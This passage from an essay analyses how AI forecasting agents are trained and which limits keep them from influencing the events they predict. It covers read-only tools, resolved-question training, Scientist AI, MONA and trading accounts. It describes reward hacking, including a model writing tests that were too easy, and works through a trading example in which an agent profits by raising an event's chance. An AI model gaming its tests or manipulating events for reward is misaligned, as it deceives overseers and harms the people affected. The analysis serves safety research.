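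The forecasting results give the second argument modest support. AlphaBet, which searched during training, beat the version trained on supplied passages, but most of its improvement came from judging evidence better. An optional notebook gave it one more choice, what to write down for next time, but its forecasts did not improve. The proof is about what an agent could achieve, but training may not teach the agent to use all its options.

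Most of the actions that Gwern recommends for making a system more intelligent, such as choosing inputs or computing for longer, also need no power over the outside world. Their benefits are a reason to let a forecaster search, but not to let it send messages or spend money. The economic argument is a reason to allow those actions too, and it is strongest where speed matters. A five-minute wait for approval ruins a trade that depends on a price lasting one second, but hardly matters for a question that resolves in six weeks.

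### Prediction without a stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design, Scientist AI, in 2025. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop its central component, a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed body of data. They fear that models pick up goals nobody specified, by imitating people in their training text and by earning rewards for their effects on human judges. Their main remedy is consequence-invariant training, which never favours a predictor for the effects of its deployed predictions, though the predictor may learn to forecast those effects. They put any agency the system needs into ordinary program code that surrounds the predictor and that people can inspect.

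Their safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, some fraction of the possible predictors at each level of loss would be dangerous. R is the largest of these fractions, and C is the most that training can multiply such a fraction by. As an invented example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. It is hard to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing would make training single out dangerous predictors if it never rewards consequences, but they still treat a small C as an assumption.

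Forecasters trained on resolved questions come closer to meeting this standard than people who generally distrust reinforcement learning would expect. Their reward compares a probability with a recorded outcome that the forecast could not have affected. AlphaBet's developers also chose its final version using resolved events, which satisfies the rule against selecting models by results measured after deployment. It is unclear whether FutureWorld meets the standard, because it updates the same model every day on events that happened after the model's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would allow such results only as ordinary records in the training data for a later run.

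In other respects these forecasters are far from Scientist AI. They start from language models that have already been trained to imitate human text and, in most cases, to act as agents, whereas Bengio's predictor would not. In-loop training also puts the choice of what to search for into the model's weights, which nobody can read the way they could read program code. It is unknown whether Scientist AI would forecast as well as these systems do. The paper is theoretical, and it gives requirements rather than a finished algorithm for the step that separates facts from people's claims.

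### Six limits compared

| Limit | What it prevents | Cost in accuracy | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Sending messages, posting, trading | Not measured | Lasts until the operator adds a tool |
| Caps on calls and time | Very long research | Depends on the cap | The operator can raise them |
| Training on resolved questions | Reward for influencing events | Some useful pages are missing | Ends if training continues on live results |
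| Separate researcher and predictor | The forecast score shaping the search | Small for AlphaBet | Lasts if software enforces it |
| Scoring each date on its own | Direct credit for helping later forecasts | Possibly a less useful notebook | Ends if the operator rewards or selects on a longer record |
| Grading without outcomes | Direct reward for influence or luck | None visible so far | The grader can also monitor live research |

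Read-only tools are the strongest of these limits because they prevent actions that the training limits only leave unrewarded. AlphaBet's tools are especially strict because they can reach only a stored archive.

This strictness may make forecasts less accurate on a few questions. An agent that could email an official, much as a reporter phones people, might get evidence that no archive contains. But the same email could influence the official, and the limit is meant to keep the agent from having that power.

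Caps on tool calls are a weaker limit. AlphaBet's cap of 200 tool calls per forecast is too high to matter much. The three-search cap that Afifi and colleagues set matters more, but a model trained under a tight cap may exceed it afterwards, as the DeepSeek agent did.

Commercial forecasters already have generous research budgets. Alexander asked a forecasting system from FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites within two minutes. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, cited 212 sources and charged $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. A customer with a more valuable question would presumably pay for more research.

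Developers want to loosen the limits further. Afifi and colleagues propose letting agents run their own quantitative models in an isolated environment. Ye and colleagues suggest letting an agent divide one research budget among several forecast dates, which would require it to plan over weeks. Neither change would give the agent a way to influence events.

Deploying a model can't undo its training on resolved questions, but a company can train the model further after deployment. If it updates the model every week on the results of its own published forecasts, it has returned to live training.

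### Separating the researcher from the predictor

A developer can let one model do the research and give the articles it finds to another model that only reports a probability. Afifi and colleagues rightly object that better judgment can't recover information missing from the prompt, but AlphaBet's results suggest that the loss can be small.

The complete AlphaBet agent had a Brier score of 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo (lower is better). A copy without tools, given the articles AlphaBet had found, scored 0.628. The comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues penalized unusable answers less in the test without tools, but taking the tools away once the articles had been found apparently did little harm to accuracy.

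Those articles came from a researcher model that had been trained on forecast scores. With the untrained model's articles, the copy without tools did worse by 0.014, which is the effect of keeping the forecast score out of the researcher's training. The trained copy had still learned its judgment while searching, so this figure doesn't measure the full loss from training the two models separately from the start. The loss also depends on what material the researcher passes on. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse by more than 0.014 when it worked from prepared summaries instead of its own research.

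In return, the developer gets a researcher that has never been rewarded for finding a leaked answer and a predictor that can only output a number. The researcher is still an agent with web access, so it needs its own read-only tools.

The surrounding program can also decide whether to publish the number. Bengio and colleagues would withhold a prediction if publishing it raised the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. In the earlier bank example, the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing, and forecasts of 10% and 90% both come true if printed. Printing 90% changes the log-odds of a run by

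ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 3.58

Printing 10% changes them by −0.81. With a threshold of 1, the program would block the first forecast and allow the second. Both forecasts are honest, and a rule that people can inspect, rather than the predictor, determines which one is printed.

### AlphaBet's notebook and short-horizon credit

On each forecast date, AlphaBet starts a new conversation with a fresh tool budget. In one version it also receives a notebook from the previous date, containing its probability, its evidence and its open questions. Ye and colleagues ran 16 complete series of forecasts for each event and compared the rewards separately on each date. With two dates, the text written on the first, including the notes, gets credit of

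R₁ − R̄₁

Here R₁ is the reward on the first date and R̄₁ is the group's average. If the whole series counted, the credit would be

(R₁ − R̄₁) + (R₂ − R̄₂)

Suppose careful notes lower the first reward by 0.01, because they leave less room for reasoning, and raise the second by 0.05. If nothing else changes, the notes lower the first formula by 0.01 and raise the second formula by 0.04, so separate scoring discourages notes that would have increased the total reward.

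Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be why the notebook did not help. Each training step also took about 2.3 times as long with it. The notes might also have tied the agent to an outdated estimate. Telling these explanations apart would require training that assigns credit across dates.

The rule that leaves good notes unrewarded would also leave unrewarded an email sent on the first date to make the event easier to predict on the second. Rewarding earlier actions for improving later forecasts would be fairly safe with AlphaBet's stored archive, because an email couldn't change anything there. In a live environment with an email tool, it would reward successfully influencing the event as readily as taking good notes.

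Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this dilemma in 2025. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), trains an agent on the immediate reward for each step and never on the step's later consequences. An overseer adds a rating of how useful the step looks for the future. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA avoided this.

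Like MONA, AlphaBet has a short horizon between dates, but it lacks MONA's approval reward. A grader could rate each notebook on how much it would help the next forecast, without waiting for the next score. Training would then reward good notes, and would reward an email to a negotiator only if the grader approved of it. DeepForecaster does something similar within a single forecast. Chai and colleagues grade the summary that ends each segment of research and, when training, apply that grade only to the text written in that segment.

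Short horizons still leave room for planning. Within one date, the final score rewards everything AlphaBet did over as many as 80 rounds of tool use. Even when dates are scored separately, the reward on one date can also reinforce behavior from earlier dates. A series with good early notes will tend to score well later, when the agent is probably writing notes in the same style, so the later reward may reinforce that style. The Q-learning agent that Krueger and colleagues tested learned to cooperate in much this way. In AlphaBet, any such effect was too weak to make the notebook worthwhile.

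### Training without outcomes

DeepForecaster's grader has no access to the event's outcome, so changing the event can't directly affect the reward. The system still made good forecasts. On ForecastBench, the version trained with PPO had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.175 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.184 for GPT-5.5 (lower is better). On the Polymarket questions, it scored 0.147, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 0.153 but behind the human forecast at 0.134. Chai and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so training on outcomes might have produced a better forecaster.

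A grader of this kind is also useful after deployment because it doesn't need to know the outcome. It could check research as it happens and stop an agent that had invented a fact or drifted from the question, whereas a Brier score can't be calculated until the event is over.

### When the forecaster gets a trading account

Many people who deploy forecasters want money more than probabilities. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's general rises and falls. Neither account includes how the system was trained or whether it placed its own orders. The systems Alexander describes are usually frontier models inside a research program, so the profits aren't evidence about reinforcement learning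 on forecasts.

Ordinary investors can now connect agents to these markets through the investing app Public, which announced the service on 23 September (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Its users can have agents trade on real-world events directly or use prediction-market data as a signal for the rest of their portfolios.

Trading for money can create the same incentive as a proper scoring rule. A trader who wants the fastest long-run growth in wealth follows the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet from the trader's probability p and the market's probability m. Ignoring fees, the bet multiplies the trader's wealth by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. The logarithm of this multiple is the trader's log score minus the market's, so a small trader who can't affect the event does best by betting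 on its true beliefs.

Ye and colleagues report this difference as a measure of skill. It averaged −0.399 for AlphaBet and −0.726 for the untrained model. Someone who bet on every AlphaBet forecast by this rule would typically keep e^(−0.399), or 67%, of their money after each bet, compared with 48% for the untrained model. Training made the forecasts much better, but betting on them would still be far from profitable.

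Betting money would change a better forecaster's incentives, because its gain from influencing an event would grow with the size of its bet. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance, the agent correctly believes 80%, and it has $1,000. Under the Kelly rule, it would spend $600 on 1,200 contracts that each pay $1 if the event happens, for an expected profit of $360. If it could then raise the chance to 95%, it would expect another $180. With $100,000 and a large enough market, the extra profit would be $18,000. The same influence would improve its expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.0475, however much money was at stake.

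The trader also has a preferred outcome, which Bengio and colleagues want to rule out when they call their predictor disinterested. A forecaster with a Brier reward would gain as much by lowering the event's chance to 5% and reporting 5%, but the trader would lose most of its stake.

The effect of trading on forecasts depends on who places the trades. If a fixed program turns forecasts into orders, the forecaster's training and tools stay the same, although its forecasts now move prices. If the agent places the orders itself, the trading account is a tool for acting on the world, and the agent's instructions probably make profit the goal. If the developer then trains the agent on its profits, or keeps whichever agent earns the most, the developer is rewarding successful influence as well as accurate prediction. Having trained the original forecaster on resolved questions would not prevent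 this.

An operator could put a check between the agent and the market. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI in this kind of role. An agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and Scientist AI estimates the consequences. Both are subject to independent verification and operational controls. For a trading agent, the controls could cap the size of each position and block bets on events that the agent's other tools could affect. Developers have good reason to maintain a leak filter because it protects their own measurements, but operators would face commercial pressure against these controls, since a cap on positions costs them money whenever it blocks a profitable trade.
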